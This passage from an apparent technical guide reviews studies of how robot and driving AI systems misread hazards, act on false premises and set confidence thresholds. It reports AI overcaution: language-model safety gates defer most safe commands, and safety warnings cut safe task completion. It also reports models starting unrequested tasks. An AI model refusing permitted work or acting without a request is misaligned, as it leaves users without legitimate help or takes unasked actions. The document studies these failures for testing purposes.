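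As training went on, the models became better at both safe and dangerous tasks. In a test with a real robot arm and harmless substitutes for the dangerous objects, one model completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. When the task was to hand an object to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, it completed 89% of the safe versions and 82% of the dangerous ones.

A robot may also fail at a dangerous task because it is clumsy, and testers who count only completed tasks can mistake this for caution. Chen and colleagues therefore recorded three stages: approaching the relevant object, reaching a point where completion is imminent, and completing the task. When the task was to insert something into a power outlet, one model would have looked slightly safer than another by completed tasks (34% against 36%), but it was more dangerous because it reached the second stage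 much more often (62% against 46%).

These results don't prove that the models misunderstood the scenes, because all their training examples showed a robot doing as instructed and they had never learned to refuse. When the researchers added an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot turned back, the real arm completed only 0.4% of the dangerous tasks and did as well as before on the safe ones. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that looked or sounded alike, including the baby task. The real arm completed none of its 100 dangerous baby trials after this training, so the weakness on that task may depend on details of the set-up.

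In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared models' ability to recognise a hazard with their ability to deal with it. They placed six kinds of hazard in 30 simulated kitchens. One copy of a model had to say whether the scene contained a hazard. Another copy had to choose the next action in a household task, after seeing an example of how to deal with a different kind of hazard. The table shows some of the results when the models also received an accurate text description of the visible objects. "4B" means four billion parameters, the numbers set in training.

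| Model | Hazards named | Hazards dealt with | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.8% | 1.5% | 28.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.0% | 7.0% | 34.0 |
| Qwen 3 VL 4B | 31.2% | 9.2% | 22.0 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 57.2% | 19.7% | 37.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (100 examples only) | 92.5% | 60.1% | 32.4 |

Given only images, Gemini 2.5 Pro named 52.5% of the hazards and dealt with 33.1%. Much of its difficulty therefore came from working out what was in the picture. The description removed most of that difficulty, but the model still named more hazards than it dealt with.

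The scoring may exaggerate the gap, but it can't easily explain the largest differences. A model had to choose one particular action and state that its purpose was to remove a hazard, so a sensible action with a different stated purpose counted as a failure. Qwen 3 VL 32B identified 75.7% of appliance misuse cases but dealt with only 0.7%. When the copy doing the task received a hazard report from a separate copy, it dealt with 71.1%, so the model apparently had the knowledge but did not use it while working on the task. The same arrangement reduced its success with fire hazards from 71.2% to 43.7%.

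### Recognising danger in time

A correct interpretation helps little if it comes too late to prevent a collision. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with seven to eight billion parameters on recordings from mobile robots. The models had to classify 34,912 frames as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The researchers varied how many earlier frames the models received and whether they also received data on the robot's movement and distance from obstacles.

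The best of the 96 configurations answered correctly for 73.4% of the frames, compared with 71.6% for always answering "safe". No configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 out of 1,419.

Most warnings before an unsafe event came too early. The researchers counted "potentially unsafe" as a warning, and a well-timed warning had to leave time to react and brake, plus a margin. Even when they accepted warnings up to five seconds earlier than necessary, at most 19 of the 86 events had a well-timed one. The two best configurations gave a warning before 84 of the events, but they classified only 54% and 57% of all frames correctly, so they may simply have warned often.

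Part of the failure may come from how the researchers defined danger. They labelled most frames by distance, with "unsafe" starting at 0.35 to 0.6 m depending on the robot, but did not give the models these limits. A model could reasonably classify a scene as safe when a person is half a metre from a slow robot. Blurred images at the moment of contact may also have made the unsafe frames harder to recognise. The study is therefore stronger evidence that these small models are unsuitable as ready-made alarms than that they misunderstand scenes in general.

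### Building paired tests

A paired test keeps the objects and changes their relation or meaning. If the robot behaves the same way in both scenes when it should not, it has missed the difference. A third scene that changes only the appearance helps to show which cue the robot relies on, and a harmless look-alike reveals overreaction:

| Scene | What changes | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Wet-floor sign standing in a corridor | Starting point | Keep off the floor around it |
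| The same sign folded on a cleaning trolley | Meaning | Drive past normally |
| A wet-floor sign in another colour and language | Appearance only | Keep off the floor around it |
| A yellow advertising board of the same shape | Harmless look-alike | Avoid only the board |

A test for a car could compare a scene containing a stop sign at a junction with a second scene in which the same sign is printed on a billboard. The sign should have the same apparent size, height and brightness in both images. Otherwise the car may pass the test because the printed sign is smaller, and fail on a larger billboard.

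If the robot takes instructions, their wording should also be the same in both scenes. *HazardArena* usually changes the instruction with the scene, so a word such as "stovetop" can reveal the danger. One of the separate models used as safety judges recognised 91.6% of the dangerous cases from text alone, but only 24.2% from images alone. A better pair would use "Hand the scissors to the person on the sofa" in both scenes, with an adult on the sofa in one and a toddler in the other. Whatever the instruction assumes must also be true in both scenes, or the test will partly measure how the robot handles false premises.

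Testers should first check that the robot can do the harmless version of a task. They should also record how far it gets in the dangerous version, so that they don't count a dropped object as a refusal.

Finally, they should count misses and false alarms together. *LIBERO-Safety* reports only how often models refuse dangerous instructions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. One simple remedy is to give credit only when the robot behaves correctly in both scenes of a pair. A robot that always stops or never stops then scores zero, and one that chooses at random between stopping and continuing scores about 25%.

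False alarms matter more when real hazards are rare. Given images and text, the same *HazardArena* judge caught every fire hazard but also raised false alarms in 33% of harmless fire-related scenes. If ten in 1,000 tasks were dangerous, a judge with these rates would catch all ten but also stop about 327 harmless tasks. Only 3% of its alarms would be real, and the owner would probably switch it off.

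Someone may also place an object deliberately to deceive a machine, such as a fake sign beside a road. The machine can misread it in the same way as a billboard that happens to show a stop sign, and the same paired scenes can test for both. Past driving data can be used to estimate exposure to such billboards, but it is a poor guide to how often deliberate deception will happen, because an adversary can repeat whatever works in the place where it does the most harm. Deliberate deception therefore needs a security analysis as well.

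### Whether larger models solve the problem

Larger vision-language models recognise more hazards. When Ravichandran and colleagues compared models on 100 images, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 correctly identified 67% of the unsafe areas, and the 27-billion-parameter version identified 85%. In *SafetyALFRED*, larger models generally named more hazards and dealt with more of them. CORE also outperformed rules written in advance, which supports using these models, because no engineer can list every sign and arrangement a robot will meet.

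As models get larger, their ability to deal with hazards improves more slowly than their ability to name them. In both the Gemma and Qwen 3 families, the gap between hazards named and hazards dealt with was wider for the largest model than for the smallest. Nearly all the models that Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tested also reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had placed none.

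A larger model isn't always better at judging danger. The *HazardArena* judge with 32 billion parameters detected 83.3% of the dangerous cases, while an older one with seven billion detected 86.7%, with a similar rate of false alarms. The larger judge missed every case of damage to property, such as throwing away a wallet.

Models that reason step by step also have mixed results. Cui and colleagues compared two models, one of which used explicit reasoning. That model refused more of the instructions that would cause a physical hazard (72% against 40%) and more of the subtle traps (36% against 20%), but fewer of the openly malicious instructions (56% against 80%).

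Larger models also take longer. On a data-centre graphics card, Gemma 3 took 2.2 seconds per image with 12 billion parameters and 4.1 seconds with 27 billion. Qwen3-VL 30B, which reasons before answering, took 26.6 seconds and was less accurate than the larger Gemma. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers more than 26 m in that time. Robots that must work without an internet connection can only use models that fit on their own hardware.

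None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well misread fewer scenes. The evidence so far suggests that a larger model removes some misreadings but replaces others with false alarms, late answers, or correct answers that don't affect the robot's actions. Testers therefore need to run the model at the speed it would run on the robot and score what the robot does.

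## Tasks whose assumptions do not hold

A robot can interpret everything in view correctly and still cause harm, because its task may depend on something it cannot see or has not checked. For example, an opaque cup may hide coffee, a plate may slip from the gripper, or somebody may rearrange the kitchen while the robot is in another room. Misreading an object can also lead to false assumptions, but better object recognition would not be enough in the examples above.

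### Preconditions in classical planning

Classical planners need someone to write the assumptions down. In STRIPS, a notation from 1971, a planning problem consists of facts that can be true or false, an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. As Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, explain, each action has preconditions, which determine when the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. For heating soup, the list might include:

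| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the bowl | Bowl within reach; gripper empty | Robot holds the bowl |
| Put the bowl in the microwave | Robot holds the bowl; door open | Bowl inside; gripper empty |
| Close the door | Door open; gripper empty | Door closed |
| Switch on | Door closed; bowl inside | Microwave running |

The planner searches for a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when that action is reached. For example, picking up the bowl must come before putting it in the microwave, and if there is no bowl, the planner finds no plan.

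These preconditions cover only what makes an action possible. A robot can switch on a microwave with a metal bowl inside, so somebody has to add a safety precondition. Its wording matters because many planners use the closed-world assumption, which treats every fact not known to be true as false. If nobody has recorded what the bowl is made of, the precondition "the bowl is not metal" counts as met and the action is allowed, while "the bowl is microwave-safe" counts as unmet and the action is blocked.

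A learned planner has learned from examples which steps usually follow which, but nothing forces it to include every necessary step. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested planners on 23 simulated tasks and checked separately whether the robot reached its goal and whether it ended in a safe state. In one task, the robot had to water a plant next to a power strip, which meant grasping the strip, moving it away and then pouring. GPT-4o mini recognised the electrical hazard in all 100 runs, but in 52 of them its first plan put the strip somewhere safe without picking it up first. The robot went on to water the plant in 32 of those 52 runs, and all 52 ended unsafely.

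The planner worked from a text description in these runs, so a misread image can't explain the mistake. A classical planner would not have produced such a plan, because holding the strip is a precondition of putting it down. The models in the benchmark date from 2024, and newer ones may well omit fewer steps.

A higher success rate can also hide the problem. When the watering can was made easier to grasp in another set-up, GPT-4o mini watered the plant in 100% of runs instead of 64%, but the share of runs in which it did so safely fell from 36% to zero.

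Analysts also have to work out a learned planner's assumptions themselves, and they may discover late that one is missing. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that an early error can stay dormant until a later step involves contact with an object.

### The premises of heating soup

Suppose a household robot hears "Heat the soup in the microwave and bring it to me." The task depends on at least six kinds of premise:

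| Kind of premise | In this task | How it could fail | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction exists and is meant | The user asked for soup | The sentence came from a television | Don't start; ask if the user may have spoken |
| The object is present | A bowl of soup is on the counter | The counter is empty | Check the fridge, then ask |
| The object has the assumed properties | The bowl is microwave-safe and has no sealed lid | The bowl is metal | Use a glass bowl instead; refuse if the user insists on the metal one |
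| Earlier steps succeeded | The bowl is upright in the microwave | It tipped over on the way in | Check before closing the door; don't switch on |
| The state has not changed since the robot observed it | The microwave contains only the soup | Somebody has added food wrapped in foil | Look again just before switching on; stop the microwave if it is already running |
| Other people behave as assumed | The user waits in a chair | A child runs into the robot's path | Stop gently enough not to spill the soup |

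If all six premises hold, the robot should act. If one is uncertain, it should first check whatever it can see, and ask the user about things only they can know. Refusal makes sense when no safe way of doing the task remains. For example, a robot asked to heat soup that is in a metal pot should not refuse if it can move the soup to a glass bowl from the cupboard.

A planner can easily neglect the properties of a container. *ResponsibleRobotBench* includes a microwave task in which the planner has to choose a suitable one. GPT-4o achieved the heating goal in 48 of 100 runs but met the safety condition in none of them. The other four models never achieved the heating goal.

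Requesting help does not always solve the problem either. When the robot had to cut fruit near a person's hand, GPT-4o requested help in 88 of 100 runs and completed the task safely in 80. But it sent 168 requests, 80 of which were repeats. In a different task, it sent seven requests in one run and still failed, because the remaining problem was in the robot's movements. The simulated helper also responded every time, but a person in another room may not.

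### Robots that start without an instruction

The most basic assumption behind a task is that someone has asked for it. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language-action models wait for an instruction. They ran six trained models in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. They tested each input in 200 runs, using the same starting positions and random seeds for every input so that only the wording changed. They counted a robot as not having started only if it touched nothing, completed nothing and kept its arm within 5 cm of its starting position.

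| Input | Models tested | Runs in which the robot started | Runs in which it completed some task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text | 6 | 100% | 2.5% to 94.0% |
| "do something" | 6 | 100% | 0% to 90.0% |
| "xxx" | 6 | 100% | 1.0% to 86.5% |
| A task with an object that isn't there | 1 | 100% | 63.5% |
| An impossible task, such as "eat the cream cheese" | 2 | 100% | 61.0% and 73.0% |

Without an instruction, each model tended to do the same one or two tasks. π0.5 usually put a bowl on a plate, while a version of NVIDIA's GR00T most often put a wine bottle on a rack or turned on the stove. When the instruction named a different task in the same scene, two GR00T models did that task in 92% and 96% of runs. In these models, then, the instruction affects which task they do but not whether they start one.

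The training data probably explains this. Every example pairs an instruction with a demonstration of the task, and some developers remove the moments when the robot stands still. The data therefore contains no examples in which the right response is to do nothing.

Jang and colleagues tried three ways of keeping the robots still:

| Method | Runs without a task in which the robot stayed still | Effect on ordinary instructions |
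|---|---|---|
| Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction | 0% for all six models | Success fell in five models, in one from 75.5% to 1.0% |
| A gate that compares the first planned movements with those for empty text, and holds the arm if they are nearly the same | 96% to 100% for five models; 66% to 100% for π0.5 | π0.5's success fell from 96.0% to 73.5% |
| Retraining with some instructions replaced by empty or meaningless text, and standing still as the correct response | 87.5% to 100%, 1% to 57%, and 25% to 81% in three training runs | Little change |

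The added sentence made three of the models complete more unrequested tasks, apparently because they treated it as part of a task description. A similar warning works better on planners that reason in text. Jang and colleagues note that it made the planners in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* decline more often.

After retraining, the robots no longer completed unrequested tasks when given meaningless instructions, and they hardly ever touched anything. But in two of the three training runs, the arm often drifted by more than 5 cm. Retraining did not help with instructions that named a missing object: the robots started every time and completed some task in 66% to 70% of trials. They had learned to recognise meaningless text, but not to tell whether a task was possible in the scene.

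A switch that blocks movement when there is no command is a simple precaution, but it lets through overheard remarks and vague commands like "do something". Testers also need to record the text that reaches the model, because one software package replaces an empty instruction with "Perform the task."

Other researchers train models to refuse. Hsieh and colleagues' *Do What?* (2025) is about teaching vision-language-action models to reject impossible instructions, and RationalVLA can reject an instruction before the robot moves. The choice of training examples is likely to be crucial. If every impossible instruction contains an odd verb such as "eat", a model can learn to reject the verb. Pairing "pick up the mug" with one scene that contains a mug and one that doesn't would force the model to check whether the mug is there. The robots in the *HazardArena* tests learned to turn back when their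 training included dangerous scenes, so this kind of training can work.

Jang and colleagues used one simulated kitchen layout with no hazardous tasks, so their results show unrequested actions but not harm. It would be more serious if a real robot turned on a stove unasked.

### A logic checker with faulty facts

Another approach is to check a learned planner's output against written rules. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a program that draws logical conclusions from safety rules and a record of the scene. The program simulates each step of a plan and checks whether the resulting state is dangerous.

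In one example, the plan is to heat a metal pot in a microwave. The scene record doesn't include the pot's material, but a general rule treats all pots as metal. The first six steps pass. At the seventh, switching on the microwave, the program combines three facts (the microwave is on, the pot is inside, and the pot is metal) and rejects the plan. It then sends the reason to the language model. In a similar example with soup, the model responds with a plan to pour the soup into a glass bowl.

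On 210 kitchen tasks, the planner produced hazardous plans 11.9% of the time without a checker and never with one, whether or not it received explanations. But when it was told only that a plan was invalid, it wrongly refused 33.0% of safe tasks. Giving it the reasons reduced this to 20.2%, which is still high. Rules can also contain false premises. For example, the rule about pots would block a glass pot, even though it would be safe.

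Wu and colleagues used a scene record that people had checked by hand for these tests. To find out what happens when the record is wrong, they altered it in three scenarios:

- A plate to be heated was both plastic and metallic.
- The contents of a spray bottle for cleaning were unknown.
- The knife needed to slice a tomato was missing from the record.

The system never went ahead with a hazardous plan. It asked the user about the plate and the bottle. For the missing knife, the paper's text describes a rejection, while its table lists a question.

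All three alterations left a visible sign of the error, so the test assumes that perception errors will appear as contradictions or gaps. If a camera system confidently recorded a metal plate as plastic, the recorded facts would be consistent and the checker would approve the plan. The knife's absence was noticeable because the plan needed a knife. If perception had missed a bottle of bleach beside the ammonia, no step would have failed for lack of it.

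Such errors are likely in practice. Wu and colleagues' own perception system scored 76.3% for identifying objects in simulated kitchens, on a measure that penalises both missed and invented objects, and took almost three minutes per scene. They acknowledge that the checker cannot detect a hazard that the perception system misses. The hazard rate of zero is therefore evidence of how well the rules and reasoning work when the scene record is correct.

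### Contracts written before the task starts

A task contract states the premises of one task in a form that software can check. SafeGate, which Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, uses three kinds of condition. For the soup, they might be:

| Condition | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Throughout the task | Nobody is within 30 cm of the hot bowl |
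| Guard | Before a particular action | Before switching on, the bowl is microwave-safe and nothing else is inside |
| Abort condition | Stops the task as soon as it is true | There are sparks in the microwave |

SafeGate first uses a language model to look for hazards in the command, the surroundings and the available information about the user. It then matches each hazard to a human-written template, which supplies the conditions for the contract. Finally, it applies fixed rules to authorise, reject or defer the task. It rejects the task if it finds a severe hazard that no condition could prevent, and defers it if important information is missing or a hazard has no template.

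Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two language models used on their own and two systems that check commands against safety constraints. The ambiguous commands were ones where the right response was to ask for more information:

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
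| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

The language models avoided unsafe commands largely by deferring commands too readily. GPT-4o deferred 48.2% of the safe commands and Gemini 79.5%, including routine ones such as fetching a towel from a shelf. SafeGate was far more useful, but it made a decision on nearly three quarters of the ambiguous commands without asking. The same researchers created the benchmark and the first templates, so the templates may fit the benchmark's commands better than commands given in a real home.

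Excessive caution also leaves safe tasks undone. In *ResponsibleRobotBench*, adding a safety warning to the instructions for four tasks reduced GPT-4o's safe completions from 59% to 21%. Runs that ended safely but without completing the task rose from 7% to 52%. The same kind of warning raised safe completions by a smaller model, Qwen 7B, from 19% to 47%, so testers can't assume that a warning will affect every planner the same way.

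Contracts can also make a robot refuse too often. Read literally, the invariant in the soup example would prevent the robot from ever handing over the bowl. The invariant needs an exception for a person who is ready to take the bowl, or the robot should put the bowl on a table.

The opposite problem is a premise that nobody wrote down. Obi and colleagues criticise earlier systems for catching only what an engineer thought to check. SafeGate reduces the problem by having a language model search for hazards, but its default is to authorise. If the model overlooks a hazard, there is no template to match and no reason to defer. Before relying on a contract, analysts should therefore check each step for the six kinds of premise and record any premises the contract omits.

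### Checks during the task

A contract that holds when a task starts can fail a minute later. SafeGate checks the guards before each action, the invariants after it, and the abort conditions both times, but it checks nothing during the action, which is a problem when the action is long. If pouring takes five seconds and a child reaches for the bowl after two, a check at the end comes too late, so conditions involving people need continuous monitoring.

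After a violation, SafeGate stops and rejects every further action. This prevents the planner from overriding the stop, but a robot holding hot soup still needs to put it down. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot remains responsible for its load after it abandons a task. They cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. A contract should therefore specify how the robot stops, and the check has to leave enough time for it to do so.

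Checks can also rely on stale evidence. How quickly an observation goes out of date depends on what was observed. A bowl's material stays the same all day, while a person walking at 1.4 m/s can be more than 4 m from where they were observed after three seconds. A contract should give a maximum age for the observation supporting each premise.

A record that a robot completed a step may mean only that the robot attempted it. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later, somebody asks the robot to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and the task record may list it as cleaned. Tsai and colleagues propose keeping the cloth restricted until the robot has evidence that this particular cloth is clean. Without that evidence, the robot should wash the cloth again, choose another one or ask.

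They also suggest a test in which the final scene always looks the same, but the robot has either cleaned the cloth, been interrupted or only recorded the cleaning as done. Testers then measure how much paint ends up on white fabric. The test is only a thought experiment so far, but it would catch a weakness that a test starting from a fresh scene would miss.

### Replanning when the evidence changes

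A planner can keep several possibilities open instead of assuming that a premise is true or false. In Azran and colleagues' system, RoVLaP, a vision-language model estimates the probability of each relevant fact from the camera image. If the image doesn't show enough to judge a fact, the estimate doesn't change the robot's belief state.

RoVLaP then selects the most likely combinations of facts until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and looks for one plan that works in all of them. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the bowl is in a closed cabinet and a 90% chance that its gripper is empty. If these are independent, there are four possible states:

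| Bowl in cabinet | Gripper empty | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 54% |
| No | Yes | 36% |
| Yes | No | 6% |
| No | No | 4% |

With a threshold of 90%, the plan has to work in the first two states. The robot therefore opens the cabinet before reaching for the bowl. Opening the cabinet does no harm if the bowl is elsewhere.

During the task, RoVLaP uses new images to update the probabilities. It replans if the states it planned for have become too unlikely, if the next action is unsafe given those states, or if it has finished the plan without reaching the goal. This avoids replanning after every contradictory image.

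In simulated household tasks, RoVLaP succeeded in 86.7% of the simple tasks, 57.1% of the medium ones and 66.7% of the hard ones. A planner that treated the same model's answers as certain succeeded in 40.0%, 21.4% and 0%. These figures measure task completion, so they show that treating the answers as uncertain makes a robot more capable, but not how much harm it prevents.

The threshold is the main safety concern because RoVLaP selects states by their probability, regardless of how bad a mistake would be. If there is a 4% chance that the bowl is metal, a plan that meets a 90% threshold may not account for it. When a false premise would be dangerous, it would be better to keep the dangerous possibility in the plan until a check rules it out.

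Repeated observations can also create false certainty. RoVLaP combines estimates by multiplying their odds. If it starts undecided and three images each suggest an 80% chance that the bowl is plastic, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. This calculation treats each image as independent evidence. If the bowl is metal painted to look like plastic, the model makes the same mistake on three images taken from the same angle. Azran and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the model leans towards the right answer whenever it can see the relevant fact, and the painted bowl violates that assumption. Tapping the bowl or asking the user would provide better evidence than another photograph. How well the model's confidence matches its accuracy determines how far to trust its probabilities and when a low one should lead the robot to ask for help.

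### The pickup truck that moved the wrong way

Driving software also makes assumptions about what others will do. On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, according to information Waymo submitted for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, which was still at an angle and occupying more than one lane (Insurance Journal, 2024). Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody.

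In a statement quoted by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, which led its software to predict the pickup's movement incorrectly. Waymo began updating its cars on 20 December. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall (2024) lists 444 affected systems, all repaired by 12 January 2024. Waymo's recall report is dated 13 February, after the repairs were complete.

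The public documents do not describe the prediction software in detail. The false assumption was probably something like "a vehicle moves in the direction it faces" or "a vehicle moves independently of the one in front". Both are nearly always true, so they are easy to learn from ordinary traffic and easy to leave out of a specification. Every car with the same software shares the same assumption, so one unusual truck could cause two collisions within minutes.

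The word "persistent" suggests that the cars could have noticed the problem. If a car repeatedly predicts that a pickup will move one way and the pickup moves another, the observations contradict the premise. The software could then rely on the pickup's measured motion and leave more room. But this safeguard needs time to collect evidence, and recent motion is a poor guide when a vehicle is about to turn. A single wrong prediction may be noise, so a monitor that reacted to each one would make the car brake needlessly.

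Each catalogue entry should state both the condition and the assumption it breaks. For example, a pickup towed backwards at an angle across two lanes breaks the assumption that a vehicle moves in the direction it faces. Applying the guide word "reverse" to that assumption also suggests a car backing out of a driveway, a van sliding down an icy hill and a car facing backwards on a transporter.

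## What low confidence does and does not reveal

A robot may plan around a 90% chance that its gripper is empty, and a car may discard every detection below a certain score. Both need their models' confidence estimates to be roughly right. Models can produce these estimates in at least three ways, each of which measures something different.

### Where the numbers come from

The confidence estimate that takes the least computation comes from the network's own output. Many networks give each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and the score of the chosen answer serves as the confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) applies this to robot arms. OpenVLA, one of the models it studies, divides each movement into seven parts, such as opening or closing the gripper, and the paper averages the scores of the seven chosen values. This average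 measures how strongly the model prefers the movement to others, not the chance that the task will succeed.

Another source is disagreement among networks trained separately on the same data. Patel and Jung run four lidar detectors and calculate two kinds of uncertainty for each detected car:

- spatial uncertainty = 1 − average overlap between the networks' boxes
- existence uncertainty = 1 − average score, counting a network that found nothing as 0

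Suppose three of four networks detect a car, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the fourth detects nothing. The existence uncertainty is 1 − (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) ÷ 4 = 0.4. If the three boxes overlap by 80% on average, the spatial uncertainty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The third source is distance from the training data. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal representation of a new scene with its representations of the training scenes. The score is close to 1 when the new scene is far from every training scene and close to 0 when it matches one. The calculation uses no record of successes or failures, so the score measures how unfamiliar a scene is but does not show whether the robot will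 fail there.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the detections with a confidence of 80%, for example, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts outputs into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of outputs in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

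If half the outputs have an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, while the other half have 0.6 for both, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

How well confidence ranks correct outputs above wrong ones is a separate quality, usually measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every correct output has higher confidence than every wrong one.

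A confidence score can rank outputs well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a detector gives every correct detection a score of 0.97 and every wrong one 0.92. The ranking is perfect, but anyone who reads 0.92 as the probability of being correct will trust detections that are always wrong. A robot that succeeds in 80% of its tasks and always reports 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to predict which tasks will fail.

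Ranking recordings by confidence is enough to choose which hundred a person should review, but comparing the risks of two actions requires calibrated probabilities. Developers can often improve calibration after training by using cases with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts the original scores into new ones. Platt scaling is a common method. A curve that always rises keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot improve the ranking.

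### What a threshold trades away

Suppose a detector finds all 1,000 real cars in a set of recordings but also reports hundreds of cars that aren't there. The numbers below are invented:

| Lowest accepted score | Real cars accepted | Real cars discarded | False objects accepted | False share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 960 | 40 | 240 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 780 | 220 | 30 | 3.7% |
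| 0.9 | 450 | 550 | 5 | 1.1% |

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removes 95 false detections, but also 450 detections of real cars. A team with a target only for false detections would choose 0.9.

A small drop in confidence can also make a car ignore an obstacle for long enough to crash, as in the braking example. If rain lowers a stopped car's score from 0.55 to 0.48 for three seconds, a threshold of 0.5 discards every detection in that time, but a threshold of 0.45 would keep them. One remedy is to use two thresholds, so that a weak detection makes the car ease off the accelerator and only a strong one triggers emergency braking.

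### When the fallback is the danger

A system's reaction to low confidence can also cause harm. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² because its confidence has dropped. Another car is following 30 m behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. The second car hits the first at a relative speed of 12 m/s. If the first car had slowed at only 2 m/s², the same driver could have braked at 3 m/s² and the gap would have shrunk by less than 7 m.

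Whether other fallbacks are safe also depends on where the vehicle is. Stopping is usually safe in a car park but not on a level crossing. Handing over to a driver who is looking elsewhere takes seconds that may not be available on a bend.

The right response to a possible obstacle depends on the risk of the fallback, such as hard braking, as well as on the confidence score. Suppose hitting an obstacle would do 100 units of harm and hard braking would prevent it. Hard braking itself does an average of 20 units of harm with a car close behind and 0.5 on an empty road. It is then worthwhile if the chance of a real obstacle is above 20% in traffic, or above 0.5% on the empty road. At a score of 0.1, the vehicle should therefore brake hard on the empty road but respond more gently in traffic, provided that a score of 0.1 corresponds to about a 10% chance that the obstacle is real.

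A dangerous fallback needs its own entry in the catalogue. The condition should include both what lowers the confidence and what makes the fallback dangerous, for example glare at a tunnel exit and another vehicle less than 1.5 seconds behind.

### A threshold carried from clear weather into rain

Patel and Jung tested whether a threshold chosen under one condition still works under another. They trained four lidar detectors on each of two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, and kept a detection only if at least three of the four agreed on it. They aimed to limit the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames (single lidar scans). Wrong detections included boxes badly placed around real cars as well as phantoms.

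To choose a threshold, they used a method called Learn then Test. It tries thresholds from the strictest to the loosest and keeps the last one that passes a statistical test before the first failure. The chosen threshold meets the limit with a probability of at least 95%, provided that the frames are independent and new data resemble the data used to choose it. Patel and Jung then applied it unchanged under another condition and calculated a 95% interval for the share of wrong detections there. This leads to one of three verdicts:

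| Verdict | Where the interval lies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | At or below the limit | Use the threshold if enough real cars also reach the planner |
| Not applicable | Above the limit | Choose another threshold, restrict the operational design domain, or add protection in tracking, fusion or planning |
| Not determined | On both sides of the limit | Record more data and treat the condition as unverified |

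A separate threshold for rain works only if the car can detect rain, and detection errors add to the risk.

A good ranking does not ensure that a threshold still works when the weather changes. A threshold chosen for a 10% limit let through an average of 9% wrong detections in clear weather and 17% in rain. The AUROC, which measures the ranking, rose slightly from 0.844 to 0.856, so a team that checked only the AUROC would have missed the increase in wrong detections.

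Accepted detections are wrong more often in rain mostly because a larger share of all detections is wrong there: 42%, compared with 33% in clear weather. If the threshold accepts 80% of correct detections and 22% of wrong ones in both conditions, then out of 100 detections it accepts about 54 correct and 7 wrong ones in clear weather, and 46 correct and 9 wrong ones in rain. The wrong share rises from about 12% to 17%, which matches what Patel and Jung measured for all accepted detections pooled. The average wrong share per frame started lower, at 9% in clear weather, and rose more because the wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames.

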